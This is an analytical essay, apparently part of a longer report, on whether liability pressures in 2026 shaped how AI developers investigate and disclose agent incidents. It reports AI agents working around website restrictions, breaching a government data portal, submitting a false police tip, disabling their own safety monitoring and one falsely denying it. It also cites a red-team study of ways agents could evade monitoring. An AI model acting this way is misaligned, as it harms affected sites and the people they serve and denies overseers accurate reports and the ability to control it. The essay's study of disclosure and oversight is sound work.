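Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes another accident less likely, but tests without real websites may reveal less about how Claude behaves on them.

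OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Eight states had sued the company less than a week earlier, so fear of liability had not stopped it from disclosing embarrassing findings.

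But OpenAI did not publish everything it knew. California's complaint says that the company recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI defined these incidents the same way in both counts, the 19 cases it published were less than a quarter of the total. Bonta also alleges that the company refused to give details of every incident it knew about, and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

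These allegations come from an opponent of OpenAI. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI investigated the incidents enough to count them but limited what it disclosed. It had an obvious legal reason to withhold details, because the office requesting them was also considering whether to sue. It may also have worried that the details would help hackers.

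Some public bodies affected by AI incidents learned of them months later. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

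A company may report an incident late because it wants to hide the incident or because it hasn't noticed it. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California's complaint argues that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. The alleged failure was in investigation, so faster disclosure rules would not have fixed it.

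### Outside evaluators and a shelved model

OpenAI gave two researchers, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to test the system it uses to monitor its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring as of July. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

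A company might leave its agents unmonitored because it fears the evidence it would find, but it might also do so because it lacks time or money. OpenAI invited outsiders to look for gaps in its monitoring, which a company trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do. It also acted on the criticism. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models.

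Ramakrishnan worries that evaluators depend on developers for access. In this case, the developer granted access and the evaluators still published unwelcome findings. The example does not show how often developers refuse access, or which subjects they keep outsiders from studying.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

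According to the economic models, liability should discourage this kind of test less than most. OpenAI had not released the model to customers, so a bad result could prevent future injuries without helping past customers sue. A study of whether an older version of ChatGPT had made users ill could help those users sue, as in the case of the cosmetics company that has already sold its wrinkle cream to millions of people.

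### Accounts from inside the companies

Some former OpenAI researchers have said that the company held back unwelcome work. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had left after concluding that it was hard to publish high-quality research there. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. People who lose their jobs to AI generally cannot sue its developer, so concern about public opinion or regulation would explain this episode better than fear of lawsuits.

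The researchers' warning in the Lines complaint, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", concerns commercial pressure and dates from May 2024, five months before Garcia sued Character.AI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* makes the more serious allegation that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. If OpenAI did suppress warnings, someone there had already identified the risks, so the allegation is more about disclosure and the company's response than about investigation.

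AI developers can also tighten publication review for reasons other than legal risk. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that, mainly because of competition, Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish and had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Such a delay can keep safety findings from the public even if no lawyer asked for it.

As of early December 2026, no instruction, written policy or testimony comparable to the messages about lawyers' advice that emerged from Meta appears to have become public from OpenAI, Anthropic or Character.AI. Their lawyers may well review research before publication, as lawyers at many large companies do, but that would not show that the lawyers stopped or changed any of it.

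The closest allegation about records concerns copyright. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) imagine a plaintiff's lawyer telling a jury that OpenAI trained its models on a pirated library, gave the library a blander name and then deleted it. If accurate, this would be evidence of how OpenAI handled records that could help copyright owners, not of whether it avoided studying dangers.

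### Warnings after the Meta verdicts

Many of the warnings about AI research followed Meta's two losses in March 2026. Eberly, summarising Vanian's reporting, writes that developers were studying how their models behaved and how to make them safer, but the public knew much less about how AI products affected people in everyday use. Researchers feared that companies would focus on technical questions and neglect the effects on people, especially children. Eberly adds that legal risk could make this worse.

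In October, VandeHei and Allen made the related prediction that companies' top lawyers would push for less candour, because the companies that warn most honestly also create the most evidence that a danger was foreseeable. They also described the opposite argument, that developers could defend themselves by pointing to their frequent warnings and efforts to protect users. They gave no example of a lawyer who had already told a company to be less candid.

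OpenAI's and Anthropic's main disclosures that autumn concerned the behaviour of agents, not the health of chatbot users. The researchers had described this imbalance as already present in March, so the verdicts cannot have created it. Agents had also just broken into real computer systems, which gave both companies an urgent reason to study them. Detecting an effect of the verdicts would require knowing how many studies of users each company ran before and after March 2026. OpenAI published figures on users in distress five months before the verdicts, but a single publication cannot establish a trend.

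### Other pressures on developers

Developers had several other reasons to investigate and disclose more in 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes some that arose at almost the same time. California served a subpoena on OpenAI a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate its own inquiry into AI developers. Companies were also beginning to adopt the White House's new safety framework.

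Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed under that framework to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). California and New York had already passed their incident-reporting laws. A company that made a disclosure in October 2026 could therefore have been trying to comply with the law, influence regulators or prepare for an audit.

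Publicity also mattered, because Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and OpenAI could not have kept that incident secret for long. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) adds another possible motive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when several states subpoenaed it in June, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about serious risks. That would be an effect of liability to shareholders rather than to people the product injures.

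Competition can reduce or increase safety research. The plaintiffs in the Lines case allege that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o because of pressure from other AI companies. But businesses will hesitate to buy agents that ignore instructions, so a developer also has a commercial reason to find out why its agents ignore them.

AI developers are also unusual in having warned about their own technology for years. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and California says in its complaint that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four non-profit groups cited the companies' own alarming acknowledgements when they asked a court to stop five developers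 from building new models.

A company with this history may keep studying catastrophic risks after an ordinary manufacturer would have stopped. It would also find it harder to plead ignorance, since a court could ask why it did not test for a danger that its chief executive had publicly described. Both points apply less to slower, less dramatic harms, such as a small increase in depression among regular users.

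As at Meta, outsiders would find almost no trace of a study that a lawyer stopped before it began. Garcia's settlement ended her case before a trial could reveal more about how Character.AI studied its users. The private suits against OpenAI, many of which California's courts have consolidated, may produce internal messages like those from Meta. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal, and courts could keep some internal research from the public in the same way. Even if nothing were sealed, lawyers searching the company's files would find only the proposals and objections that somebody had written down.
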